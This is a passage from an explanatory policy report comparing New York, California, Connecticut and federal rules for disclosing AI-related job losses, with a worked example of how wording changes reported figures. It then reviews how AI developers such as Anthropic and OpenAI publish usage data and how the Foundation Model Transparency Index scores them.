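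The bigger problem with this explanation is that the box covers automation of every kind. No employer reported that a warehouse robot, a self-service till or ordinary office software had contributed to any of 28,300 job losses. Machines were replacing workers long before chatbots were, so at least a few employers probably should have ticked the box but didn't.

The employers may have wanted to avoid an awkward admission. Sarah Rodehorst, the chief executive of a company that sells human resources software, told Bloomberg that there was "real reputational risk" in attributing a layoff to AI, according to Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). An employer also gains nothing by ticking the box, and doing so may attract questions from the department, journalists and the workers losing their jobs.

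Companies have the opposite incentive when they talk to investors, who may see AI as a sign of efficiency and falling sales as a sign of trouble. In February 2026 Jack Dorsey, founder of the payments company Block, linked a 40 percent staff cut to AI tools and said that the business was strong. A Resume.org survey of 1,000 US hiring managers found that 59 percent emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026). The survey did not measure how much these managers exaggerated, but if many did, Challenger, Gray and Christmas's figure is too high and New York's zero is closer to the truth than it seems.

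Researchers could test both explanations by comparing each company's WARN notices with what it told investors in the same months. If a company credited AI on an earnings call but left the box empty, its two accounts would conflict, though the comparison wouldn't show which was accurate. To find out, the department would have to examine the work itself, for example by interviewing laid-off workers and checking six months later whether software was doing their tasks, colleagues had taken them over, or the company had hired replacements. Lawyers told Bloomberg Law that the department's staff already contact employers often about their notices and sometimes audit them. The state would probably learn more from inspecting twenty employers that have praised AI in public than from another 750 notices.

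Some employers may not have understood the question. National Law Review notes that the state changed the form without amending the WARN statute, so an employer may wonder whether it has to answer. Gutstein and Uddin (2025) describe the box as mandatory in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs*. Employers may also be unsure what "technological innovation" covers, or whether technology must be the only cause. The claims manager at the insurer could leave the box empty in good faith, reasoning that the lost client would have forced the layoffs anyway.

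AI can also lead to layoffs in more than one way. The California committee describes how Oracle laid off 30,000 people to help pay for AI infrastructure. AI contributed to those layoffs even if it didn't take over any of the workers' tasks. A company in that position could reasonably answer New York's question either way. The state could test how much the wording matters by giving half of its filers a version with definitions and examples and seeing whether they tick the box more often than the other half.

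The last explanation is that AI mostly affects posts that employers leave unfilled, which layoff notices don't record. The New York Fed's figures fit this well, since service firms using AI were about twelve times as likely to have hired fewer people as to have laid anyone off. Reuters (2026) similarly reported that job losses through attrition or gradual restructuring in California may never trigger a notice. To test this explanation, researchers would need payroll records from offices that adopted AI and from similar offices that did not. If headcount fell faster in the offices that adopted AI, but layoffs were no more common there, AI's effect would be in the unfilled posts.

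On the evidence so far, unfilled posts and the filing thresholds probably explain more of New York's result than concealment does, but they can't explain all of it because the box covers so much.

### California's displacement notices

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 951 on September 30, 2026. It amends the state's own WARN law, which requires 60 days' notice from sites with at least 75 employees, mainly when they lay off 50 or more people within 30 days. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), an employer has a further duty if AI or other automated technology caused the layoffs "in whole or in substantial part" by replacing or automating jobs. Its notice must then include:

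1. how many layoffs are substantially due to the technology, in which occupations and at which locations
2. which of those workers' job functions the technology will take over
3. the type of AI system or other technology
4. a statement at the top that the notice is for a "technology displacement"

The state's Employment Development Department must publish summaries of these notices, along with a statewide total every quarter. If the insurer's claims office were in Sacramento and the insurer accepted that its software was a substantial cause, readers would learn that the insurer had automated the reading of claim forms and how many claims handlers had lost their jobs as a result. That would help officials plan retraining far more than a ticked box would.

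California's law also settles some of the doubts about New York's question. The duty is in a statute, technology need not be the only cause, and the law does not cover layoffs made only to pay for data centres. But it does not define "substantial". If the insurer's managers think the lost client accounted for two-thirds of the layoffs, they could argue either way about whether the remaining third is substantial.

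Under the June 2026 draft of the law, an employer would have had to report only layoffs that AI caused "in whole", so almost any second reason would have exempted a layoff. An Assembly committee broadened the test. But the June draft would also have required employers to name the company that developed or sold the technology, and to tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. Neither requirement is in the final law.

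The duty applies only to employers that accept that technology was a substantial cause. Any other employer files an ordinary notice, which does not have to mention AI. A reader can't tell whether that employer decided that AI was not to blame or never considered the question. The law therefore gives employers a mild reason to decide that AI was not to blame, because the notice is then shorter and avoids the heading. Business groups also complained about this difference. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group argued that the June draft put burdens on AI-related layoffs that did not apply to economic layoffs of the same size.

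SB 951 also creates no specific penalty for leaving AI out. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) confirms that the existing penalties are unchanged. An employer that fails to give notice can owe each worker up to 60 days' back pay and face a civil penalty of up to $500 a day. It is unclear whether a court would treat a notice that wrongly omits AI as a failure to give notice. If courts did, the back pay alone would give employers a strong reason to disclose AI's role.

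The start date is also uncertain. Giella gives it as July 2027, but the enacted text contains no such date, and California laws without one usually take effect on the following January 1. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 951* (2026), the Employment Development Department estimated in May that an earlier version would cost $1.8 million to set up and at least $400,000 a year to run. The department also raised concerns about how long the computer changes would take.

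### Connecticut's yes-or-no question

Connecticut's law is simpler. The state put its layoff question into a broad technology law, Public Act 26-15, which the governor signed on May 27, 2026 (Boudjalis, 2026, *Connecticut's New AI Law*). Since October 1, employers that file a federal WARN notice with the state must also disclose whether the job losses are "related to" their use of AI or another new technology, a phrase Paul Hastings quotes from the act.

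Employers must disclose whether there is a link to AI, even if the answer is no, so a reader can tell a denial from a skipped question, which isn't possible with an empty box on New York's form. The Connecticut Department of Labor also asks for notices on company letterhead, signed by an authorised representative. A journalist or former employee can check a signed denial against the company's other claims, and many people will hesitate longer before signing a false statement than before leaving a box empty.

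"Related to" is a broad test. Lawyers writing in National Law Review read it as asking whether technology was a contributing factor, which would cover the insurer even if the lost client mattered more. It would also cover layoffs in which AI played a very small part, and some employers may answer yes to be safe. Connecticut's answers could therefore overstate AI's role while New York's understate it.

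| | New York | California, SB 951 | Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual minimum layoff | 25 people and a third of the site | 50 people in 30 days | 50 people and a third of the site |
| Required link to technology | It contributed | It was a whole or substantial cause | The layoffs are related to it |
| If the employer sees no link | Leaves a box empty | Says nothing about AI | Must say so |
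| If it sees one | Names the technology | Gives numbers, job functions and type of system | Says so |
| Unfilled posts | Not covered | Not covered, but the state must study hiring | Not covered |

Connecticut relies on the federal thresholds, so fewer employers have to answer its question than New York's. If the insurer laid off 40 people after leaving 30 posts unfilled, it would file nothing in any of the three states. New York legislators proposed a bill in 2026 that would address this. The automation displacement protection bill, described in National Law Review, would count positions an employer eliminates because of technology over any twelve months, so an employer could not avoid the duty by spreading its cuts over the year. Beyond disclosure, the bill would entitle affected workers to 90 days of continued work, equivalent pay or retraining.

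California has put off the question of unfilled posts. SB 951 requires the Employment Development Department to report to the legislature on AI and hiring by January 1, 2028. The report may recommend that employers give public notice when they stop hiring for an occupation because of AI, but it needs to include only one of four listed items. One of those is a summary of existing research, so the department could comply without collecting anything new from employers. New York's AI Labor Information Act, which awaited the governor's signature in August 2026, would address the question more directly, through yearly reports that cover hiring and unfilled posts.

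## Proposed regular reports by employers on AI and jobs

Two bills would make employers report regularly on AI and jobs, whether or not they had a mass layoff, whereas a layoff notice records only that an employer dismissed many people at one site. The federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require four counts every quarter, and New York's AI Labor Information Act would require a yearly report. Both would cover jobs that employers leave unfilled, where much of AI's effect may lie. But both rely on employers to work out how many jobs AI affected, and an honest employer could arrive at figures that differ by a factor of four.

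### The federal bill

Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the federal bill in 2025 as S. 3108. Two Democrats and a Republican introduced a House version in June 2026. That version, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would cover publicly traded companies and federal agencies from the start. The Secretary of Labor would then have 180 days to write rules on which other companies must report, based on factors such as size, revenue and industry. Until then, privately held companies would not have to report, even a family-owned supermarket chain with 50,000 employees.

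Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, an employer would have to report four numbers for its US workforce:

1. people it laid off, substantially because AI replaced or automated their functions
2. people it hired, substantially because it adopted AI
3. posts it decided not to fill, substantially because AI replaced or automated the work
4. people it is retraining, or helping to retrain, for a reason substantially due to AI

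Even a single dismissal counts, unlike under the layoff notice laws. The employer must also give its industry code but not the workers' occupations, although the Secretary could require those too. Without them, the Department of Labor might learn that insurers had cut 5,000 jobs because of AI but not whether the workers were claims handlers or programmers, which it would need to know to plan retraining.

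The reports would go to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the part of the department that produces the official jobs figures. The bureau would have to publish a summary within 60 days of the end of the quarter, which leaves it 30 days to process employers' reports. Every other quarter it would also analyse the net effect on jobs.

The bill would also require the bureau to publish "the data underlying such reports," but it is unclear whether that includes each company's own figures. The bill requires procedures to protect confidential data only for companies that are not publicly traded, so a publicly traded company could reasonably worry that journalists would see its figures.

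The House text contains no penalty. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is already a crime, but that law would hardly affect an employer that makes a low estimate in good faith, and it would not apply to one that files nothing.

Congress has several other bills on the subject. *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, counts six in the year to mid-March 2026 that explicitly aim to assess or address AI's effects on the labour market. Their two priorities are better data and more training. One of the six, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, mainly concerns the government's own projections and research. Senators have also introduced a Workforce Transparency Act, S. 4476.

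### New York's yearly reports

New York's bill went further through the legislature. Its sponsor, Senator Michelle Hinchey, first proposed a tax on companies that replaced workers with AI, to help pay for the damage. According to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026), she dropped the tax because nobody could say clearly where the money should go. The versions collected in New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8706B* (2026) show that the reporting duty became broader, as the threshold fell from more than 100 employees to more than 50 and coverage expanded from businesses resident in New York to those operating there. Bloomberg Law's *New York Moves Toward Mandate on Disclosing AI Impact in Hiring* (2026) reported that the Senate gave the bill final passage on June 4, 2026, days after the Assembly passed it.

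The final text of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026) would also require every publicly traded company that does business in the state to report, whatever its size. By March 1 each year, an employer would have to estimate how many employees it displaced, how many it hired, how many had their hours cut or increased, and how many previously filled posts it decided not to fill, counting changes "due in full or in part" to AI. The employer would also have to describe what it uses AI for, how often, who oversees it, and how it protects sensitive personal data.

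The text does not limit the counts to jobs in New York. A bank with 40 employees in Manhattan and 9,000 in other states could report on either group. The state's Department of Labor could settle this when it designs the form. It would need to, because it must publish a yearly report on AI's effects in the state by sector, location and business size.

That report would contain totals, not individual companies' answers. The Business Council of New York State's *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)*, an opposition memo from an employers' group, argues that the report could still expose trade secrets. This worry seems exaggerated for statewide totals, but less so for totals covering a small industry where one company employs most of the workers. The bill also has no clause keeping individual companies' reports confidential.

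An employer that fails to report could pay up to $500 a day, or $182,500 for a full year. But if it corrected the failure within 90 days of the department's notice, the department would have to waive or reduce the penalty. A company could therefore wait for a warning and still pay little or nothing. As with Britain's proposed fines, the penalty is for failing to report, and the text does not mention inaccurate estimates.

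| | Federal bill (House text) | New York bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Listed companies, federal agencies, and other companies the Secretary selects | Businesses with more than 50 employees, and all listed companies, that operate in the state |
| How often | Every quarter | Every year |
| Required link to AI | Substantially due to AI | Due in full or in part to AI |
| What employers count | Layoffs, hires, unfilled posts, retraining | Displaced workers, hires, changes in hours, unfilled posts |
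| What the public sees | Quarterly summaries and underlying data | A yearly report with totals |
| Penalty | None | Up to $500 a day, after a chance to comply |

In early December 2026, it was unclear whether Governor Kathy Hochul had decided on the New York bill or would sign it. She has until the end of the year. NYPIRG's *With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate* (2026), a statement from a campaign group, counted 388 bills awaiting her decision on November 4. She signed 40 and vetoed 21 in the following weeks, according to Clark's *Full list* (2026). Giella, writing on December 3 about state laws on AI and layoffs, does not mention the bill, which suggests it had not become law.

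One of the vetoed bills would have made AI companies warn users that answers may be wrong. Hochul thought it might violate free speech protections (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). A similar argument defeated part of the conflict minerals rule. That argument is probably weaker here, because employers would report to a government department rather than put a message in front of their customers. Her earlier veto of a health privacy bill may be a better guide, because she considered that bill unworkable and employers say the same about this one.

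She could also sign it in return for changes. Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, suggests that a deal might delay the first deadline, March 1, 2027. The first reports would cover 2026, so without a delay employers would have to reconstruct a year of decisions on a form the department has yet to design.

### One company, three honest answers

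An invented example shows how much depends on the wording. A listed software company with 10,000 employees, all in the United States, installs an AI tool that answers customers' questions. In the same quarter it lays off 300 people, leaves 150 posts vacant when people resign, and retrains 100 support staff for other jobs in the company. It hires nobody because of the tool. Its managers know the following about the people affected:

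| Staff | Why the company needed fewer of them | Laid off | Left vacant | Moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat agents | The tool now does nearly all their work | 80 | 30 | 20 |
| Phone agents | Fewer calls, about half because of the tool and half because the company withdrew an old product | 140 | 50 | 80 |
| Supervisors and accounts staff | Mostly weak sales, though AI now does about a fifth of their work | 80 | 70 | 0 |
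| Total | | 300 | 150 | 100 |

The company has better information than most employers would. It still has to decide what "substantially due to" AI means, because the bill does not define the phrase. One manager thinks that AI must be the main cause, so only the chat agents count. Another thinks it is enough for AI to be a major cause among several, which brings in the phone agents. The company's lawyer points out that "substantial" can also mean anything more than trivial, and a fifth of someone's work is not trivial. The federal form would then look like this:

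| Line on the form | AI was the main cause | AI was a major cause | AI's part was more than trivial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laid off | 80 | 220 | 300 |
| Hired | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Posts not filled | 30 | 80 | 150 |
| Retrained | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Jobs lost (laid off plus not filled) | 110 | 300 | 450 |

The company could honestly give any of the three answers, but the largest loss, 4.5 percent of the workforce, is about four times the smallest, 1.1 percent. If a new head of personnel switched from the left column to the middle one the next year, the company's reported losses would nearly triple without any change in how it used AI.

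The line for unfilled posts could lead readers to count some lost jobs twice. It covers posts that someone held in the previous quarter and that the company has decided not to fill, which, read literally, could include the posts of people it laid off. On the widest reading of "substantially", the company would then report 300 layoffs and 450 unfilled posts, and anyone who added the two would get 750 lost jobs instead of 450. The line would also miss slow decisions. If a phone agent left in February and the company gave up looking for a replacement in September, the post would never appear, because nobody had held it in the quarter before the decision.

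New York's test, "in full or in part", leaves the company less choice. It would have to include every group, so it would report 300 people displaced and 150 posts unfilled. But that puts a chat agent whose whole job has gone to software in the same total as a supervisor who lost her job mainly because sales were weak. It is also unclear whether "displaced" covers the 100 people who lost their old jobs but moved to other teams. If it does, the company would report 400 people displaced.

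The House text does not override state laws, so a listed company operating in New York could have to file four federal reports and one state report a year. It might truthfully tell the federal government that 80 people lost their jobs because of AI and tell the state that 300 did.

A form could fix much of this by asking for two numbers, one for jobs where AI was the main reason and one for jobs where it contributed, and by explaining both with examples like the ones above. The company would then report 110 and 340, and readers would know what each number meant, though the company would still have to judge why its phone calls fell.

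### Whether employers can know the answer

Critics mainly object that no definition will help if employers cannot identify the cause. David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, told National Law Review that attribution is ambiguous outside clear cases such as chatbots replacing support agents. He said most AI tools make workers more productive rather than directly replacing them. He therefore expected the data to be "inconsistent" and wanted policymakers to focus on retraining instead.

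Kertai's point applies, for example, to an office where AI software saves each of ten accountants a tenth of their time. Nine people can then do the work of ten, so when one resigns the firm does not replace her. The office has one less job because of AI, but AI automated only a tenth of her work, and a manager who looked only at her post might truthfully report that AI had not replaced it.

The Business Council makes the broader claim that separating AI's effects from those of market conditions and routine restructuring is "statistically speculative and operationally impossible". That is too strong, because the New York bill requires only estimates, and some employers already attribute job cuts to AI when it suits them. Block, for instance, attributed its 40 percent staff cut to AI in a letter to shareholders. A company that can do that can presumably report an estimate, though the estimate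 may be wrong.

GovAI also questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI or identify the workers most likely to lose their jobs. It warns that governments may overreact to fears of job losses and spend money in the wrong places, or prepare too little and leave workers without support. Unreliable reports could lead to either mistake.

Estimates of AI's role in layoffs in 2026 vary widely with the question asked and who answers it. SkillSyncer, which tracks layoffs, had recorded 267 layoff events by July 1, and AI or automation was cited as a contributing cause in 56 percent of them. Gallup found in June that only 1 percent of laid-off workers named AI as the primary reason. SkillSyncer counts events, which are often large, while Gallup counts people, who may never learn why their employer chose them. Gallup noted that its figure may be too low, because AI can enable wider restructuring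 that employers do not describe as AI-driven.

Supporters reply that lawmakers have to start somewhere. Representative Sara Jacobs, who sponsors the House bill, said Congress needs the information because "we don't yet know when, how or to what extent" AI will transform the workforce. Hinchey calls her bill a starting point. The New York State Senate press release on it emphasises that the data would be collected regularly, so officials could see which industries and regions were changing.

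The reports would provide new information. In June 2026 Oracle disclosed that its workforce had fallen from 162,000 to 141,000 in a year, and separately stated in its filing that adopting AI had led to reductions. Oracle did not link the two, so a reader cannot tell whether AI accounted for 500 of those 21,000 jobs or 15,000. Under the federal bill, Oracle would have to give a figure. Also, only the employer knows when it has considered filling a post and decided against it.

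Trends could also be useful even if the totals were wrong. If each employer interpreted the question the same way every year, a doubling of reported job losses would probably reflect a real change. But companies tend to copy one another's reports, as the modern slavery statements showed, and many would get their interpretation from the same few law firms. That might make the figures more consistent, but it would probably also make them lower, since a cautious lawyer is unlikely to recommend the widest definition.

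Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, doubts that the trends would mean much. He thinks the totals may lead lawmakers to faulty conclusions without a precise, standard way to measure AI's effects across firms, and he adds that AI changes a great deal within a single reporting year. New York's timetable supports his second point. An employer that laid someone off because of AI in January 2027 would report it by March 2028, and the department would have another 120 days to publish its totals, so the public might learn of the layoff almost 18 months later. Bloomberg Law reported that the bill's backers wanted real-time data. The federal bill would come much closer to that, since a January layoff would appear by the end of May. Frazier would prefer New York to work with AI developers, which can see how people use their models.

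The errors in the example above are large and have no known direction, which weakens the argument that imperfect data is better than none. A labour department that received a figure of 110 from one company and 450 from an identical one could not use the reports to decide how many retraining places to fund, though it could use them to decide which companies to call.

New York's proposal to publish only totals should make employers more candid, as they seem to have been in the New York Fed's survey. But investors, unions and journalists could not use those reports to put pressure on particular companies. Lawmakers should promise confidentiality if they want good statistics and publish company names if they want to change what employers do. The House bill's clause on underlying data leaves employers unsure whether their individual reports would be published, and they would probably prepare for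 publication.

### Measuring AI use and jobs separately

Governments could instead survey employers only about facts they can look up, such as whether they use AI, since when and for which tasks, and not ask them about causes. Statisticians would link the answers to payroll records and compare companies that use AI with similar ones that don't.

In the example, the software company had 10,000 employees and lost 450 jobs, a fall of 4.5 percent. Suppose that similar companies without such a tool shrank by 3 percent over the same period because sales were weak across the industry. The tool's estimated effect is then a loss of 1.5 percent, or 150 jobs. The company's own figure was 110, 300 or 450, depending on how it read the form. A comparison for a single company is unreliable because the company might have shrunk for other reasons, but across several hundred such companies many of these other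 effects would cancel out.

This method would also detect the lost accounting jobs, because the office's headcount fell whether or not anyone blamed the software. It can count losses that employers would never report. If the software company's cheaper support wins customers from a rival that uses no AI, the rival may lay off 50 people and truthfully report that AI replaced none of them. A study that compared whole industries or regions could detect those 50 lost jobs.

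But a study that used the rival as part of its comparison group would underestimate the tool's effect, because the rival would look like a company that had shrunk without AI. Companies that adopt AI also differ from those that don't. They may be growing faster, which would hide job losses, or they may already have been planning to cut costs, which would exaggerate them. Statisticians have to make assumptions about all this, just as a personnel manager does, but they publish their assumptions so other researchers can test them.

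The United States already has most of what it needs for regular reports on AI and jobs. The Census Bureau regularly surveys businesses about whether they use AI, and employers file quarterly payroll reports for unemployment insurance that cover more than 95 percent of US jobs. But in most states, the payroll records include workers' earnings and not their occupations, so officials cannot use them to distinguish a customer service chat agent from a programmer. Adding an occupation to each record would be tedious for payroll departments, but it may tell officials more about AI than a new report on the causes of changes in employment would.

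The House bill would allow part of this. The Secretary could add the required disclosures to an existing Labor Department or Census survey, and employers could comply by answering it. That would reduce paperwork and reach employers through a system they know. However, employers would still have to report how many layoffs were substantially due to AI, so the attribution problem would remain.

Official statistics also have problems. President Trump dismissed the commissioner of labor statistics in August 2025 after a weak jobs report, and that autumn's government shutdown kept the Bureau of Labor Statistics from publishing an unemployment rate for October. The federal bill would give the bureau thousands of new reports every quarter and 30 days to process them. Careful studies based on linked records would also take longer than the reports, and might describe the effects of software that companies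 had already replaced.

The two approaches could be combined by using payroll records to check employers' reports. If companies that reported heavy losses to AI had shrunk much faster than similar companies that reported none, the reports would be informative even if the exact numbers were unreliable. If both groups had shrunk at the same rate, the department would know that the reports mostly reflected how employers had interpreted the question. A state or federal agency could run this test on a few hundred volunteer employers before requiring every employer to report.

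## What AI developers report about the use of their models

An employer knows which jobs it has cut but may not know whether AI was the reason. Companies that build AI models can see what people ask the models to do. Anthropic and OpenAI, which make Claude and ChatGPT, publish figures on this, and economists use them to study which kinds of work AI is taking on. Publishing is voluntary, so each company decides what to count and when to release it. The main AI laws in the EU, California and New York require developers to disclose a good deal about training data and safety, but not how their models affect jobs.

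### What a developer can see

Staff at the imaginary insurer in Albany that bought software to read claim forms might paste the forms into a chatbot. The chatbot's developer then has the text of each conversation, the account it came from and usually the country. If the insurer's programmers instead connect its computers to the model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, the developer has the requests and the answers, and can work out that the model is summarising claims thousands of times a day.

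The developer can't tell what the insurer did next, because the developer's records would look much the same whether the insurer laid off 60 claims handlers, left 30 posts vacant, or kept everyone and settled claims faster. Anthropic has acknowledged that its analysis tool covered only what happened within conversations with Claude, not how people then used the results.

In other cases, the developer doesn't know who the customer is or doesn't see the use at all. The insurer may buy a finished claims product from a software firm that sends the forms to the model through its own account, so the developer may know the software firm but not the insurer. The insurer may also use the model through a cloud company that resells access. Anthropic's published figures include only the API traffic that comes directly to Anthropic. If the insurer downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, the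 developer has no record of the use. Although a few developers make most of the best models, they are a less complete chokepoint than the smelters in the minerals trade because customers can bypass them by downloading a model.

### How software sorts the conversations

Developers can't publish private conversations, and users would object if staff read them, so software does the sorting. The details differ between companies, but the procedure is roughly this:

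1. **Sample.** The developer takes a small share of conversations. Anthropic now does this every day, whereas its earlier reports each used seven days of data.
2. **Anonymise.** It removes or hides information that could identify the user.
3. **Label.** An AI model answers set questions about each conversation, such as whether it was for work, study or personal use.
4. **Match.** The model picks the closest entry in a standard list of work activities, usually from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people in each occupation do.
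5. **Count.** The developer adds up the labels and leaves out groups so small that the figures might expose someone.

For its January 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer questions on five subjects, including how complex each task was, how much Claude decided by itself and whether it succeeded. OpenAI classifies single messages. According to TechInformed, ChatGPT assigns each one to one main work activity and can take up to nine earlier messages into account. OpenAI publishes figures for regions within a country only where its privacy thresholds allow. In a report on workplace use, OpenAI said that nobody at the company had reviewed customers' content and that the example prompts were invented.

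Much of the error comes from matching chats to work activities. Suppose a claims handler asks a chatbot to shorten a letter that turns down a claim. The matching software could label the chat "writing letters", which people in hundreds of occupations do, or something like "explaining insurance decisions", which would point to claims handling. Both labels are correct. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared chat-log figures with a nationally representative survey of American workers and found that the chat-log method tends to put too many chats into generic activities. One of the four researchers, David Deming of Harvard, is also on the team that produces OpenAI's data, so he is familiar with the method.

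This can change a study's main result. In a study of more than 800,000 work messages from American users, OpenAI found that almost 17 percent involved tasks from an occupation other than the user's own. The share rose to 43.5 percent after OpenAI removed generic messages. These figures imply that, of every 100 messages, about 61 were generic, 17 were outside the user's occupation and 22 were inside or near it. If 20 of the 61 generic messages were ordinary parts of the user's own job, like the claims handler's letter, the share outside the occupation would fall from 43.5 to 29 percent (17 ÷ 59).

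### The voluntary record

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish usage figures regularly, though neither has to.

| | Anthropic Economic Index | OpenAI Signals, individual data |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Chat, the Cowork and Claude Code products, and direct API traffic | Free and paid ChatGPT accounts that individuals manage |
| What it leaves out | API traffic through resellers | Company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's tool for longer tasks |
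| How it sorts use | By task, occupation, type of output, country and US state | By topic, 165 work activities, country, age and typical gender of first name |
| Recent updates | January and June 2026 | May and October 2026 |
| What outsiders can do | Analyse the published totals | Download the totals and reuse them freely |

The last row describes a fairly weak form of checking. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) includes a data dictionary that explains the method, so a researcher can recalculate a trend or compare it with official statistics. But a researcher outside the company can't check whether the software labelled a sample of conversations correctly. The companies also decide when to publish. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's public dashboard still showed June 26 as the date of its last update.

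Anthropic's most useful finding about work may be that how much of a task people delegate depends on the product they use. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) compared conversations that produced a blog post or article. In chat and Cowork, the typical user went back and forth with Claude 13 times. In Claude Code, which can work alone for hours, the typical user gave one instruction. Claude had more freedom to make decisions in Claude Code for 26 of the 31 kinds of output, and about two-thirds of the overall gap arose because people delegated more of the same tasks. A company that moved its staff from chat or Cowork to Claude Code might therefore need fewer of them, even if they used AI for the same tasks.

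The term "automation" in Anthropic's index is easy to misread as meaning that people lost work. Claims Journal (2025) reported that 77 percent of companies' use of Claude through the API followed automation patterns. Anthropic counts a conversation as automated when the user gives Claude a task with little further input, such as translating a document. This includes companies that replace their translators with the API, but also companies that translate memos nobody would have paid to have translated, in which case no translator loses work.

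Trends in the index are also hard to interpret because Anthropic changes its methods. In June it increased its sampling, added a new way of classifying output and began to publish monthly figures. These improvements make it harder to compare the new figures with those from a year earlier. A statistical agency that changed its unemployment survey would normally run both versions side by side for a while.

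OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) samples messages from July 2024 to September 2026. It leaves out company accounts, so OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business use. That is a serious gap for studying jobs, because an employer that reorganised a whole office around AI would probably use a company account. OpenAI publishes separate data on organisations. It also released the breakdown into 165 activities in *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) so that researchers could match it to other economic data. They could check, for example, whether employment of translators has fallen more in countries where people often use ChatGPT to translate.

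OpenAI's studies of business use mostly show how fast it is growing. Business users sent three times as many requests to large reasoning models as they had seven months earlier, according to OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026). Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of people using Codex grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Among OpenAI's own legal staff, the typical employee generated 13 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that a model produces) in June 2026 as in November 2025. That count includes drafts that lawyers throw away, so it doesn't show how much more legal work they did. Two of the paper's authors work at universities, but OpenAI paid them as contractors, so they were not an outside check.

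In July 2025 Microsoft researchers published a similar study of 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot that scored each occupation by how far AI could help with its tasks. Interpreters and translators scored near the top. Google has given investors totals, such as the 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month its products were processing by October 2025. That total is evidence of large growth in use, but not of what the work was or who used to do it.

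None of these records includes people who don't use the products. Bick and colleagues found that workers in many occupations use generative AI, but for most tasks, fewer than half of the workers who do them use it. If 100 claims handlers send 10,000 messages, the developer's figures are the same whether each handler sent 100 or ten of them sent 1,000 each, though the effect on the office would probably be very different.

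### Asking customers what happened next

Anthropic has tried to fill some of these gaps with its Economic Index Survey, which began in April 2026 and links the answers of about 9,700 Claude users to their usage data. One in ten thought they were likely or very likely to lose their job within a year, and 38 percent of that group, or about 4 percent of all respondents, gave AI as a reason. Respondents were more worried about junior colleagues, and more than a third put the chance that one would lose their job at over 60 percent.

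These expectations come from an unrepresentative group. Only 12 percent of respondents were women, and about 30 percent worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 percent of American workers. People who delegated the most to Claude were also the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects. They may have benefited more from using it, or people who like AI may both delegate more and worry less.

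The interviews in Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), with people at 58 companies that use Claude, come closer to what a labour department wants to know. The interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, much as service firms told the New York Fed. According to Roll Call, Liya Palagashvili, an economist at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told a Senate subcommittee that slower hiring also explained data on young workers better than layoffs did. She added that some of the slowdown may have begun before the main generative AI models came out. The interviews can't show whether it did, because they rely on managers' views of the cause. Managers who agree to talk to their AI supplier may also be unusually happy with it.

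Anthropic can see both payroll and use of Claude for only one employer, itself. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that the company has been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff as its use of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) has grown. By August 2026, agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything their agents wrote would have taken even non-technical employees half the working week.

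The share of junior hires can fall while their number rises. If a company hired 100 technical staff one year, 30 of them junior, and 200 the next, 40 of them junior, the share would fall from 30 to 20 percent while the number rose by a third. Anthropic is also growing very fast and sells the product it is studying, so it is a poor guide to an insurer whose sales are flat. But the method is good. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. A developer can't follow its customers' employees this way without their personnel records.

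Anthropic and OpenAI deserve some credit for publishing results that could embarrass them, such as the smaller share of junior positions in Anthropic's technical hiring. But either company could stop publishing at any time, or leave out an awkward figure without outsiders knowing.

### Scoring how open developers are

Since 2023, a team of university researchers has compared developers in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude.) The index scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, which cover how it built its main model, the model itself, and how the model is distributed and used. A company gets a point for disclosing something, whether or not what it discloses is good.

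According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), every company in the first edition was opaque about some important subjects, including training data, the people who worked on that data, and downstream impact. In the second edition, in May 2024, the companies gave new information mainly about their use of human labour to create data, the computing power used for training, and their rules for users. All of these concern a company's own decisions. Companies writing modern slavery statements similarly said more about their own offices than about their suppliers.

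The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. The score fell partly because the researchers made the test harder, revising the indicators and adding some on usage data and monitoring. They also scored several companies for the first time, including the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies were least open about their training data, their computing power, and the use and impact of their models after release.

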